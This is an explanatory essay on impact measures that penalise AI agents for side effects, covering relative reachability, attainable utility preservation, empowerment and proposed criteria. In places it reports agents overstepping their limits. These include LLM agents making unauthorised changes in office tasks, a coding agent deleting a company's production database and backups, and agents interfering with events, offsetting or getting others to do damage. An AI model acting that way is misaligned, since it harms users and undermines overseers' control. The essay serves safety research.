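# What makes an impact measure for AI agents natural or principled

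## Side effects and the idea of penalising impact

An impact measure is a number that represents how much an AI agent has changed the world. Designers subtract it from the reward the agent earns for its task, so that when there are several ways to do the task, the agent scores higher by choosing one that changes the world less. This is meant to prevent side effects, which are changes to the environment that the task did not call for.

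In a standard example, a designer rewards a robot for crossing a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The robot has learned correctly, but it walks into the vase and breaks it because the reward depends only on where the robot is and how soon it gets there. Breaking the vase doesn't lower the reward, whereas going around it would lower the reward slightly by taking more time.

The designer could add a negative reward for breaking vases, but as Amodei, Olah and colleagues pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), this protects only vases. The same robot might short out an electrical socket or gouge the walls, and it may not be feasible to list every such disruption in advance. A reward that depends on one aspect of a large environment amounts to indifference about all the others, so an agent that optimises it will accept major damage to them for a tiny gain on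 the task.

Classical AI faced a related difficulty, the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Someone who wants a logical system to reason about an action has to specify both what the action changes and the enormous number of things it leaves alone. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) extend the comparison to rewards by splitting the ideal reward into two parts. The first part concerns the task, and designers tend to get it roughly right because the task is the reason they built the agent. The second part concerns how the agent should treat its surroundings whatever the task is, and it has to cover everything else that could happen.

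Agents built on language models now produce the same failure in office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of 11 frontier models on 201 simulated office tasks. The models made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal. Ambiguous instructions made this more common, but the rate still averaged 8.4% on tasks with hidden traps and no ambiguity. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses "harmful success" for cases in which a coding agent finishes a benign job but also does harm, such as deleting unrelated files. It raises the concern that users, reassured by the finished job, won't look for the damage.

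An agent can also cause damage by misjudging what its actions will do. According to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small maker of software for car rental companies, in April 2026 with a single call to the company's cloud provider. The article attributes some of the danger to agents acting on guesses. Lindner and colleagues consider only side effects that would remain even if the agent behaved optimally for its reward. Misjudging a command is a different problem, and a penalty on change helps only where the agent can foresee the change.

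### Rewards, policies and values

Most of the concrete proposals use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. At each time step the world is in some *state*, which includes facts such as where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. The agent picks an *action*, the world moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness, and the agent receives a numerical *reward*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent tries to learn the policy with the highest expected total reward. Researchers call this set-up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the chances of what comes next depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

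Later rewards usually count for less. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.66 now if it arrives after four steps and about 0.53 if it arrives after six. If the vase route takes four steps and the detour six, the robot's only incentive to break the vase is a gain of roughly 0.13.

The *value* of a state is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible. The *Q-value* of an action is the same total, given that the agent takes that action first. Both depend on the reward function, so the same state can have a high value for one goal and a low value for another. A third concept, the no-op action, is specific to this literature and stands for the agent doing nothing for one step. In a simulated grid, the no-op is one of the available actions, but it is much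 less obvious what it would be for a car on a motorway.

### The general form of the penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split an impact penalty into separate choices, and most later work has kept the split. In words, the formula is:

total reward = task reward − λ · d(actual state, baseline state)

The *baseline* is the state we compare the actual state with, such as the state the room would be in if the robot had never moved. It is used only to measure change. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes this use from another, in which a do-nothing baseline sets the level of performance that an agent ought to beat. The *deviation measure* d is the rule for calculating how far the actual state is from the baseline. The *scale* λ is the amount of task reward the agent loses per unit of deviation.

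Many deviation measures have a further part inside them. Krakovna and colleagues noticed that their own measure and a rival one share a structure:

d(s, s′) = Σₓ wₓ · f( Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s) )

Here s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, and x ranges over things that might be valuable, such as the ability to reach a particular state or score well on a particular goal. Vₓ is how well placed the agent is with respect to x, and wₓ is a weight. The *summary function* f turns each difference into a contribution to the penalty. It can count only losses, or both losses and gains.

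An impact measure penalises side effects rather than forbidding them, because some tasks can't be done without irreversible effects. Engineers who work on safe learning often use hard constraints, which are fine when the engineer knows exactly what the agent must avoid. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to make an omelette. Breaking eggs is irreversible, just as breaking a vase is. A rule that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable would save the vase, but it would also forbid the omelette, however large the reward for cooking it. The difference is that the omelette requires breaking eggs, while the robot can cross the room without breaking the vase.

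A weighted penalty can respect that difference without anyone telling the agent about eggs. In an invented example that ignores discounting of the penalty, breaking the vase is a deviation of 0.4, breaking the eggs is a deviation of 0.6, and each is penalised once. With λ = 0.5, the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.2, which is more than the 0.13 the agent gains from the shortcut, so it goes round. The penalty for breaking the eggs is 0.3, so if the omelette earns 1, the agent is still 0.7 better off cooking than standing idle.

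The formula has no term for whether the task required a change. It penalises breaking the eggs as well as breaking the vase, and the agent still makes the omelette only because the reward is large. In the example, λ has to be above about 0.3 to save the vase and below about 1.7 to permit the omelette. If the omelette had earned a reward of only 0.15, the upper limit would have been 0.25, and no single λ would have handled both cases. A good result therefore also depends on the deviation measure, because no λ can correct one that gives large values to changes people don't mind and small values to changes they do mind.

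Experiments show the same tension. In the toy worlds of *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and the scaled penalty for ending the episode was also 1. With the penalty weighted by λ, the net reward for finishing was 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a cruder penalty on language-model agents that do favours for one another, penalising favours that harmed an absent team. Harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1% among the favours designed as traps, but the share of favours the agents did overall also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. The penalty targeted a harm the experimenters had already identified, so the result is evidence that penalties can make agents less helpful, but not evidence about any general notion of impact.

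Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how badly the task reward might be wrong. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent runs instead of fixing it in advance, which yields a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. Neither approach determines what d should be.

### From low-impact proposals to working agents

The early proposals were designed for very powerful systems. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein 2017, though the paper is dated 2015) starts from an AI with a goal such as making paperclips or filtering spam. A weak system pursues such a goal in the ways its owners expect, but a strong one might filter spam by shutting down the internet. The usual remedy is to add safety clauses to the goal, beginning with a ban on killing people, but Armstrong and Levinstein observe that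 the list of clauses has to grow with the system's power. They wanted to replace this list with one general concept of low impact. Their utility function is U = u − μR, where u represents the task, R is the penalty for impact and μ scales the penalty. They also require u to have an upper bound that the AI can easily get close to, because otherwise a big enough gain on the task could outweigh the penalty for any amount of impact.

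Their baseline was the world in which the AI had never been switched on. They suggested several candidates for R, one of which compares billions of variables, from the air pressure in Dhaka to the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They did not build an agent.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought the problem to machine-learning researchers in 2016, using an office-cleaning robot as its example instead of a superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues called the penalty an "impact regularizer", after the terms that statisticians add to a model to stop it from fitting its data too closely. They also suggested giving the agent a fixed budget of impact, or learning the penalty from many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over the furniture. They acknowledged that a penalty written by hand still needed a definition of "change to the environment",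 and that the obvious definitions had unwanted results.

Krakovna later described Armstrong and Levinstein's paper as exploring impact more philosophically. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, she said she had needed to see what a measure would do in a specific example, because otherwise the idea wasn't grounded. In 2018 her group at DeepMind published relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. The group tested it in gridworlds, toy environments made of a few squares. The same year, Alexander Turner's online essay *Towards a New Impact Measure* proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. *Conservative Agency* later tested AUP experimentally, and in 2020 Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied it to more complex environments.

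### A simple concept in place of a list

Proponents of penalising impact hope that impact is simpler than human values. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his 2016 article *low impact* that "have fewer side effects" might have a simple core that an AI could learn from a manageable amount of training, whereas a list of bad effects has no such core, because what counts as bad depends on everything people care about. A list also fails when the agent gains an ability that the people who wrote the list never considered. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna called the project "minimalistic value alignment", since the agent may not do exactly what people want but at least avoids turning everything into paperclips. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) likewise presents low impact as an easier target than the full range of human values.

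Researchers have given two reasons why limiting change in general might protect the particular things people care about. Amodei and colleagues argue that the present state of the world may already reflect human preferences, so a disruption is more likely to make things worse than better. Turner and colleagues treat reward design as a repeated game in which designers specify a reward, watch what the agent does, and correct the reward. Correcting it is useless if the agent has already destroyed what the corrected goal requires. An agent that keeps many goals attainable will probably keep the right one attainable too, even if no one has written it down.

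Their experiments give this some support. They drew the other goals at random, with no information about which side effects mattered, and found that five were enough to produce the cautious behaviour they wanted. The result is striking, but it comes from tiny grids. The random goals assigned a number to every possible state of the grid, so the description of the environment already included the position of each crate and vase, whereas in the real world someone has to supply that description.

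Researchers have disagreed from the beginning about whether the simple core exists. Yudkowsky thought that low impact ought to be simpler than "avoid bad impacts", but admitted that nobody could yet state it. His example was an AI told to paint all cars pink. It should let people notice their pink cars, but if the paint is made of self-replicating machines, it should not let them go on replicating, even though both effects are consequences of the task. Turner found that an agent that penalises every effect tries to keep its surroundings from changing, and that an agent that exempts the effects of others has a reason to get them to do what it would be penalised for doing. He took this as strong evidence against a simple core, but later changed his mind. He decided that the mistake was to think about effects on the world at all, and that impact is a change in the ability to achieve goals. Krakovna,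 whose measure resembles his, told AXRP that a useful measure with no information about human preferences is probably impossible.

So we need to ask whether any such concept exists, and what would count as having found it. Good behaviour in a handful of gridworlds can't settle the second question on its own. Krakovna and colleagues concede that there may be bad incentives they have not thought of. And if someone patches a formula until it passes every known test, those tests can't distinguish it from a formula that captures what impact is.

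## The criteria proposed for a natural impact measure

In 2018, in the first version of their relative reachability paper, Krakovna and colleagues named four properties an impact measure should have and tied them to examples of agents behaving well or badly. Later that year, Turner listed sixteen criteria. Many of these concern how the measure is defined, such as whether the definition depends on human values and whether it would still make sense in a world unlike ours.

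### Four properties taken from examples

One of the four properties, drawn from the vase and omelette examples, is that the measure should penalise an effect if and only if the agent could have reached its objective without causing it.

Another property is that the measure should penalize the agent only for its own effects. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer while an agent crosses the room on an unrelated errand. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalized for every irreversible change, whoever causes it, has a reason to take the dish off the belt, a behavior called interference.

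Irreversible effects should also carry a larger penalty than reversible ones. Suppose an agent must save a vase that is about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt and smash. Saving the vase changes what would have happened, but this change is reversible because someone can still smash the vase later. Without this distinction, a measure would discourage rescuing a vase as strongly as breaking one. Finally, the penalty should grow as irreversible effects accumulate. If breaking one vase already incurred the maximum penalty, the agent would have no incentive to avoid breaking the next.

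In a later version of the paper, Krakovna and colleagues organise the argument around three bad incentives instead. These are interference, insensitivity to the size of the damage, and offsetting, in which the agent undoes the effects of its own actions to lower the penalty. They call avoiding these a bare minimum for an agent that is both safe and useful, a more modest aim than defining impact.

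Turner included three of the four properties in his own list and left out the one about unnecessary effects. He also objected to starting from "effects", because he thought this confused the world with a description of it. When a vase breaks, one observer might record a single effect, and another might record forty shards and some displaced air. Turner thought it highly unlikely that anyone could find a robust way to detect effects across descriptions and environments without appealing to human values.

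The earlier example illustrates Turner's objection to "necessary". The robot that walks through the vase collects a discounted reward of about 0.66, and the robot that goes round it collects about 0.53. A robot can cross the room without breaking the vase, but it can't score 0.66 that way. Calling the breakage unnecessary therefore requires deciding that 0.53 is good enough, and the reward function doesn't include that decision. Turner suspected that "unnecessary" effects often come from optimising the reward harder than we would like. In Krakovna and colleagues' approach, the decision depends on the choice of the scale λ.

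### What the measure should not depend on

Four of Turner's criteria are that the measure should be goal-agnostic, value-agnostic, representation-agnostic and environment-agnostic. Being goal-agnostic is meant to let a designer attach the measure to any task and trade it off smoothly against the task reward.

Turner calls a quantity value-laden if an agent couldn't reliably work it out without a lot of complicated information about human goals. For example, the output of a neural network trained to score "bad change" is value-laden, but the share of initially reachable states that are still reachable is not. He wanted to avoid value-laden measures for two reasons. First, an impact measure is a safeguard in case the agent has learned human values wrongly, and a safeguard that relies on the same learning will probably fail at the same time. Second, a measure that reliably told good changes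 from bad would make the rest of the problem trivial, since designers could drop the task and have the agent maximise good changes. These are good reasons to want a value-agnostic measure, but they don't show that one exists.

Independence from representation means that the same actions with the same consequences should get roughly the same impact, however the agent represents them. When a vase breaks, a robot that tracks household objects may register one change while a robot that tracks particles registers billions, but the measure should assign roughly the same impact in both cases.

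The last criterion is that the measure should work in any environment that a computer could in principle simulate. A penalty written for one particular gridworld fails this test. Turner's reasoning was that there should be a definition of impact on which humans would agree with aliens, and even with intelligent automata living in a Game of Life. The Game of Life, invented by John Conway, is a grid of squares that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Patterns in the grid can carry out any computation, so we can imagine minds made of them. Such minds would have no vases or bodies, and their physics would be nothing like ours.

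If agents in other worlds are to share our definition of impact, it can't mention anything local to ours. This excludes Armstrong and Levinstein's measure, which compares outcomes by features such as air pressures and stock prices. The definition can use only terms that apply to any agent anywhere, such as states, actions and goals. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP) both meet this requirement.

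Two agents can share a definition of impact and still disagree about how large an impact is. In Turner's theory, impact depends on the agent's situation. Breaking a vase has a small impact on an agent that can buy another, but a large one on an agent in a gridworld with no replacements. Distance may be the best comparison, since people in different places can define it the same way and still disagree about how far away the station is.

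### Natural kinds

Turner's most ambitious criterion is that impact should be a natural kind. *Towards a New Impact Measure* briefly explains that the measure should make sense, with a "click", and that the concept behind it should be universal and crisply defined.

Philosophers use "natural" more strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) calls a kind natural when the grouping reflects the structure of the natural world rather than human interests and actions. Samples of zinc form a natural group, while Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar form an arbitrary one. The entry lists six criteria that philosophers often suggest, some of them contested. Members of a natural kind should share natural properties, and we should be able to generalise from some members to others. Kinds should figure in laws of nature, and their members should form a kind,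 not just share one feature as white things do. Kinds should also fit into a hierarchy and have sharp boundaries, as chemical elements do, since no atom falls between chlorine, with 17 protons, and argon, with 18. Conventionalists reject this account and hold that classifications, including scientific ones, depend on the people who make them.

Impact would fail several of these tests however well it was defined. It comes in degrees, so people have to choose where low impact ends and high impact begins. It is also a quantity, not a type of thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that objects with a mass of one kilogram don't form a natural kind, although mass figures in laws of nature. Turner's hope makes more sense as the hope that impact is a natural quantity, like mass.

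Generalisation is the criterion that matters for safety. A chemist who has tested a few samples of zinc knows a good deal about other samples. If impact is natural in a similar way, an agent's good behaviour around vases and boxes is some evidence of how it will behave around power grids. That evidence is much weaker if the impact measure is a patchwork of rules.

Impact could also fall somewhere between a natural kind like zinc and an arbitrary grouping. It might be a non-arbitrary grouping that reflects human interests, like the encyclopedia's example of "culinary vegetables". Or it might be like jade, which people took for one mineral until it turned out to be two. Turner gave some support for the jade comparison in a 2020 comment, where he distinguished between using impact measures to stop very capable agents from seizing power and using them to prevent undesirable side effects such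 as broken vases or dead cats. He expected that a clean solution to the first problem would not require knowledge of what things in the world are, but that a full solution to the second would. If he is right, a single crisp definition may cover only part of what people mean by impact.

Another proposed criterion is that the measure should be "apparently rational", meaning that it needs no hacks. Turner gives the example of hard-coding the belief "I shouldn't stop humans from pressing the off-switch" into an agent. Even if a designer managed this, there would be a special part of the agent's reasoning that it could never revise, and it could not explain why. Turner wanted us to be able to put ourselves in the agent's position and tell a plausible story about why it acts as it does. He argued that a reasonable design is more likely to fail gracefully, which seems plausible, but he gave no evidence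 for it.

Two further criteria are that the penalty should be proportional to the size of the impact and to its irreversibility. Turner claimed that under AUP these are the same thing, although they sound like separate requirements. A change that the agent can easily reverse leaves most goals about as attainable as before, so AUP counts it as small. A measure that simply added size and irreversibility together would have to specify how much weight to give each. We would expect a natural concept to reduce two intuitions to one quantity in this way, and this is better evidence of naturalness than a feeling that something has clicked.

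### How the agent should behave over time

Several criteria concern an agent that acts over many steps among people. The agent should be *corrigible*, which here means willing to accept correction and shutdown, and the penalty should never make it less so. The measure should also penalise plans that would have a large impact if someone disabled the agent halfway through. Turner asks whether juggling bombs should count as low impact if the juggler is good at it. In one of his gridworlds, the agent has to cross a dog's path without running it over. The AUP agent entered the dog's path only near the end of its plan, when it would no longer have to stop there.

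This criterion is demanding. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent driving on a motorway will probably crash if it does nothing. Nearly every plan for driving there is therefore dangerous to interrupt, and a measure that strictly penalised such plans would keep the agent off the road.

Dynamic consistency requires that an agent expect to judge outcomes later the same way it does now. People often lack it. For example, we stay up in the evening, then wish in the morning that we had gone to bed early. An agent without dynamic consistency has a reason to work around its future self's judgments. Under the same heading, Turner asks that the measure penalize an agent as much for building a high-impact successor as for having the impact itself.

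Turner's earlier essay, *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, tries to isolate the effects for which an agent is responsible. At each step, his formula compares what follows if the agent acts with what follows if it does nothing, and it counts only effects that depend on the agent's action and actually happen. It also allows for people changing their minds in response to the agent. If the agent pushes a vase to the left and a person then decides to break it, the formula does not penalize the agent.

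This removes the incentive to interfere but allows *scapegoating*, or getting someone else to do the damage. Turner asked, but could not answer, how a measure could distinguish, without relying on human values, between an agent that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase and one whose action merely leads someone to break it. In *Towards a New Impact Measure* he argued that AUP largely escapes the dilemma because it doesn't assign responsibility for effects.

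The remaining criteria are more practical. The measure, or a sensible approximation to it, must be feasible to compute. Designers should be able to determine the maximum impact it allows before they switch the agent on. Turner proposed starting with a very tight limit, loosening it gradually, and stopping as soon as the agent became useful. The researcher Abram Demski warned that people would be tempted to keep loosening it. The measure should also be robust enough that people can trust it without listing every way it could go wrong.

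### The dispute over cleaning up

Turner's list includes a ban on offsetting, which means the measure should give the agent no reason to make the world more like it was, or would have been, just to lower its penalty. In the standard case, an agent earns its reward by taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then puts it back because the vase would have smashed if the agent had done nothing.

Daniel Filan, who later interviewed Krakovna for AXRP, thought the ban was wrong as stated. He imagined an agent that turns the world into diamond mines, notices that there are no humans left, and decides to put them back. In his milder example, an agent that wants to cool a data centre sees that its plan would double the concentration of nitrogen in the atmosphere, so it cheaply builds machines to bring the concentration back to normal. Restoring the world seemed to him the low-impact choice in both cases.

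Turner replied that we would prefer the agent not to destroy the world in the first place. He wanted to measure impact along the whole course of the agent's actions rather than by comparing the start with the end, because a measure that counts a catastrophe followed by a clean-up as low impact permits almost anything. Filan agreed that the agent should never have started the mines, but his point was about what it should do once they exist. Cleaning up is then plainly better than leaving things as they are, so he considered a measure that discourages it conceptually flawed.

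Filan seems right about this. The agent may have caused the disaster by mistake or while it was still learning, and a penalty on restoring the world does not prevent the original error. Turner's worry is still serious, but a measure can address it by penalizing the catastrophe in full when the agent causes it, without also penalizing the repair.

It is harder to say which changes the agent should reverse. A participant in the same discussion observed that an agent told to offset the nitrogen, but not people's new knowledge that the agent exists, already relies on a judgment about what matters. Filan distinguished fake from sensible offsetting, but when Turner asked how a measure could separate the two without value judgments, Filan said he didn't know.

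Krakovna later moved towards Filan's position. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (published as Vika, 2020), she described an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. We want it to close the door behind it, which is offsetting. She argued that whether undoing an effect is good depends on whether the effect is part of the task. Keeping the vase intact was the purpose of taking it off the belt, but opening the door was only a step towards going shopping. Lindner and colleagues make the same distinction between what an agent does on the way to completing its task and what the task is meant to achieve. They call offsetting an unsolved problem.

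### Criteria that pull against each other

This distinction between good and bad offsetting again raises the question of which effects are necessary, and it conflicts with the requirement to ignore human values. An agent can work out from its world model alone that going shopping involves opening the door, but not that the household wants groceries and doesn't want burglars.

On AXRP, Filan raised the case of an AI that finds a cure for cancer. People then live longer and do things they wouldn't otherwise have done. These effects are the reason for wanting the cure, but a designer could hardly list them all in the reward. Krakovna compared them with the pollution from a nuclear power plant an agent has built, which we would want the agent to clean up. She thought distinguishing these two kinds of effects might require information about human preferences, and said she didn't have a good answer.

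The ban on offsetting also conflicts with dynamic consistency. One way to remove the incentive to offset is to use the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each new state with what would have followed had the agent done nothing instead of its last action. Once the agent has opened the door of a house, the open door is part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to close it. The baseline has changed from a house with a closed door to a house with an open one. Stuart Armstrong commented on Krakovna's post that the penalty was therefore inconsistent over time.

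Turner had nonetheless given AUP, which uses this baseline, a check mark for all sixteen criteria, including dynamic consistency, though a mark could mean anything from "probably true" to "provably true". His marks for robustness and for the bans on interference and some forms of offsetting relied on an extra rule called intent verification, which penalises actions that don't bring the task goal closer than doing nothing would. A measure that needs a second rule to block its loopholes looks less like the single crisp concept the list requires. Turner himself asked whether his extensions corrected a few departures from a sound core or whether the formula needed replacing. By 2020 he no longer endorsed grading measures this way.

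The sixteen criteria also lack a requirement that the agent get anything done. A flat penalty on every action except the no-op, if large enough to deter the agent from acting, would satisfy nearly all of them.

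## How to measure the amount of change

A useful impact measure has to assign larger numbers to larger changes. A flat penalty on every action doesn't do this, because it penalizes moving a chair as much as burning down the house. The size of a change is determined by the deviation measure, the rule for how far the actual state s is from the baseline state s′. Researchers have proposed several such rules, mostly to fix failures in earlier ones. In nearly all the examples below, nothing moves unless the agent moves it, so the baseline is the world as the agent found it.

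### Distance between descriptions

The most obvious rule describes each state by a list of numbers and adds up the differences:

d(s, s′) = Σⱼ | vⱼ(s) − vⱼ(s′) |

Here vⱼ(s) is the value of the j-th variable in state s, such as the horizontal position of a box. The penalty is the total amount by which the variables differ from their baseline values.

In their proposal with billions of variables, Armstrong and Levinstein compared probabilities instead of values. They write X for the event that the AI is switched on, and V_w for the full list of readings in a possible world w:

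penalty = max over w of | P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X) |

For every possible combination of readings, we compare its probability if the AI is on with its probability if the AI is off. The penalty is the largest difference.

Armstrong and Levinstein had a good reason for using probabilities to measure impact. Suppose an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits and then votes for Alice instead of Bob, and that one vote decides the election. If we compared what happened with what would have happened otherwise, the breakfast would have an enormous impact. But nobody could have predicted the result, and many other small events could have changed it, so switching the AI on hardly changes the probability that Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein think the impact should count as low, and under their formula it does.

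Both formulas depend on which variables the designer picks and how the designer combines them, as Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Even with better variables, a plain distance doesn't measure whether anyone can undo the change.

One of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, usually called Box, shows why this matters. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal, and the agent can push the box but can't pull it. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can't get it out again. On a route two steps longer, the agent pushes the box to the right and can still push it back. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step, so the short route earns 45 and the long one 43.

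Leike and colleagues also keep a second score, which the agent never observes. It subtracts 10 from the reward if the box ends up in a corner and 5 if it ends up against a wall, so the short route scores 35 and the long route 43. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) still uses this test. It gives an agent the layout and the rules in writing, without mentioning safety, and pairs the grid with scenarios such as a database migration that pose the same kind of problem.

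*Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested a distance penalty on Box, with the coordinates of the agent and the box as variables. Pushing the box one square down changes its coordinates by as much as pushing it one square to the right, so the penalty gave the agent no reason to prefer the reversible push. With a low penalty weight, the agent always put the box in the corner. With a high weight, its behaviour had not settled after 20,000 episodes.

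The agent could have reduced the penalty by pushing the box right and then putting it back. But getting to the other side of the box takes four moves, which is enough to reach the goal and end the episode. Krakovna and colleagues expected the distance penalty to work if the goal were much further away, because the penalty would then build up over time. Whether the agent avoids the damage would then depend on how far away the goal is, which has nothing to do with how bad the damage is.

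### Whether the agent can get back

The natural repair is to ask how hard it would be to return to the baseline. This gives the *unreachability* measure:

d(s, s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

R(s; x) is the *reachability* of state x from state s, a number between 0 and 1. It comes in two versions. Undiscounted reachability is the highest probability, over all policies, that the agent ever gets from s to x. In a world without chance it is 1 if there is a way and 0 if there isn't. Discounted reachability also takes account of time:

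R(s; x) = max over policies of E[ γᴺ ]

N is the number of steps the agent needs to reach a state, and E is the expected value. Reachability is lower for states that are further away and 0 for states the agent can never reach. As γ approaches 1, discounted reachability approaches undiscounted reachability.

Unreachability treats a change the agent can reverse as smaller than one it can't. Earlier work on safe exploration used this idea by training a second policy solely to return the agent to where it started. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues tested a penalty of this kind on Box, and it failed too.

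The reason is slightly surprising, since Box seems well suited to a measure of reversibility. The agent must move the box to reach the goal. If it pushes the box to the right, it can push it back, but it then ends up on the wrong side of the box, so the agent and the box can never both return to where they started. The original state is therefore unreachable whether the agent pushes the box right or into the corner. The penalty reaches its maximum of 1 in both cases, so choosing the corner adds nothing to it.

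A simpler example from the same paper has two vases and an agent that can break either one. After the agent breaks one vase, it can't return to the state with two whole vases, so unreachability is 1. If it breaks the other, unreachability is still 1, so the second break adds no penalty. In any task with one unavoidable irreversible effect, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, other side effects would likewise add no penalty.

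### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues' remedy was to ask about every state instead of only the baseline. *Relative reachability* (RR) is the average loss of reachability over all states:

d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

|S| is the number of states. For each state x, we compare how easily the agent could have reached it from the baseline with how easily it can reach it now. A loss adds to the penalty. A gain counts as zero, a choice that researchers dispute. (The 2018 version used the total instead of the average.)

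The two vases give four possible states. With undiscounted reachability, each entry in the table is 1 if the agent can still reach that state and 0 if it can't.

| State x | From two whole vases | After vase 1 breaks | After both break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both whole | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only vase 1 broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only vase 2 broken | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both broken | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Unreachability of the baseline** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
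| **Relative reachability penalty** | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Breaking the first vase makes two of the four states unreachable, and breaking the second makes one more unreachable. The penalty now grows with the damage, which was one of the properties Krakovna and colleagues asked for. Discounting slightly lowers the penalty for the first break, from 0.5 to (1 + γ)/4, or 0.475 with γ = 0.9, because one of the two lost states was already a step away.

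The same reasoning explains the result in Box. Pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, while pushing it right keeps most of them reachable. In the 2018 experiments, the agent with the RR penalty took the longer route and scored 43 for penalty weights from 0.05 to 2. The result held over this forty-fold range, so it doesn't depend on a precise choice of weight.

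The paper stops at two vases, but extending the calculation to any number n is easy and reveals something odd. Each vase is either whole or broken, which makes 2ⁿ states, and the agent can reach all of them at the start. After k breaks those k vases stay broken, while each of the others can still be whole or broken, which leaves 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ states. The share of states lost is therefore

RR after k breaks = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ

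This gives 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, with each vase adding half as much as the one before. RR is sensitive to the amount of damage but not proportional to it, so it lacks the proportionality on Turner's list.

The first broken vase adds 1/2 to the measure whether the house contains two vases or two thousand. After ten breaks, breaking everything else in the house would add less than 0.001 in total. With λ = 0.5, and each loss penalised once, the robot that gains about 0.13 by walking through a vase is penalised 0.25 for the first break but only about 0.06 for the third. If its task had already forced it to break two vases, it would break a third to save time. This is a weaker form of the problem that RR was meant to solve.

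RR is also hard to apply in large environments. It requires computing the reachability between every pair of states, and twenty vases already make over a million states and about a trillion pairs. In a realistic world, the agent can also hardly ever return to exactly the same state. Krakovna and colleagues therefore define a variant that gives partial credit, e^(−δ), for reaching a state at distance δ from the target. This seems unavoidable, but it again requires a distance between states, and therefore a choice of which differences to count.

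### Empowerment and the problem of swaps

Another way to measure an agent's options is older than any of this work. *Empowerment* is the amount of control an agent has over future states. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it with a concept that engineers use for noisy telephone lines, the channel capacity, which is the highest rate at which a line can carry information reliably. Here the agent's actions are the input and what it later perceives is the output:

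empowerment = max over ways of choosing actions of I(actions; future state)

I stands for *mutual information*, the average number of bits that the actions reveal about the future state. If everything the agent does leads to the same result, its empowerment is zero. If there is no noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can produce, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains.

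Amodei and colleagues considered penalising an agent for having a lot of empowerment, since an agent with little control can't do much harm. They warned that this would create perverse incentives, and Leike and colleagues repeat the warning. One could instead penalise a fall in empowerment, on the grounds that irreversible damage reduces what the agent can bring about.

Empowerment works well for the vases. With n whole vases and enough time to break them all, the agent can produce 2ⁿ outcomes, so its empowerment is n bits. Each break removes exactly one bit, so the penalty for breaking the tenth vase is the same as for the first, a proportionality that RR lacks.

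A penalty based on empowerment can be zero when the agent loses one option and gains another. Suppose vase 2 is about to fall, and the agent catches it but knocks over vase 1. If the agent had done nothing, vase 1 would be whole and vase 2 broken. Instead, vase 1 is broken and vase 2 is whole. Two outcomes are reachable either way, so empowerment is one bit in both cases, and the penalty for smashing vase 1 is zero. RR gives a penalty of 1/4, because the state with vase 1 whole and vase 2 broken is out of reach and the new option doesn't offset that loss.

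Krakovna and colleagues make the same objection with the example of a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt. If the agent replaces the dish with a vase, its empowerment could stay the same even though the sushi is gone. An agent could destroy a great deal without penalty, as long as it replaced what it destroyed with something equally flexible.

They also suggest repairing this by counting only the outcomes that the agent could have reached from the baseline. In the vase world, the logarithm of that count would fall by one bit for the swap and by k bits for k breaks, so the measure would be proportional and would also register swaps. But it would give an infinite penalty if none of the baseline's outcomes remained reachable. Krakovna and colleagues also point out that the idea doesn't extend easily to worlds with chance, where the agent may reach a state only some of the time, and that empowerment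 ignores how long it takes to reach a state. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment is too sensitive to how the designer encodes the agent's actions.

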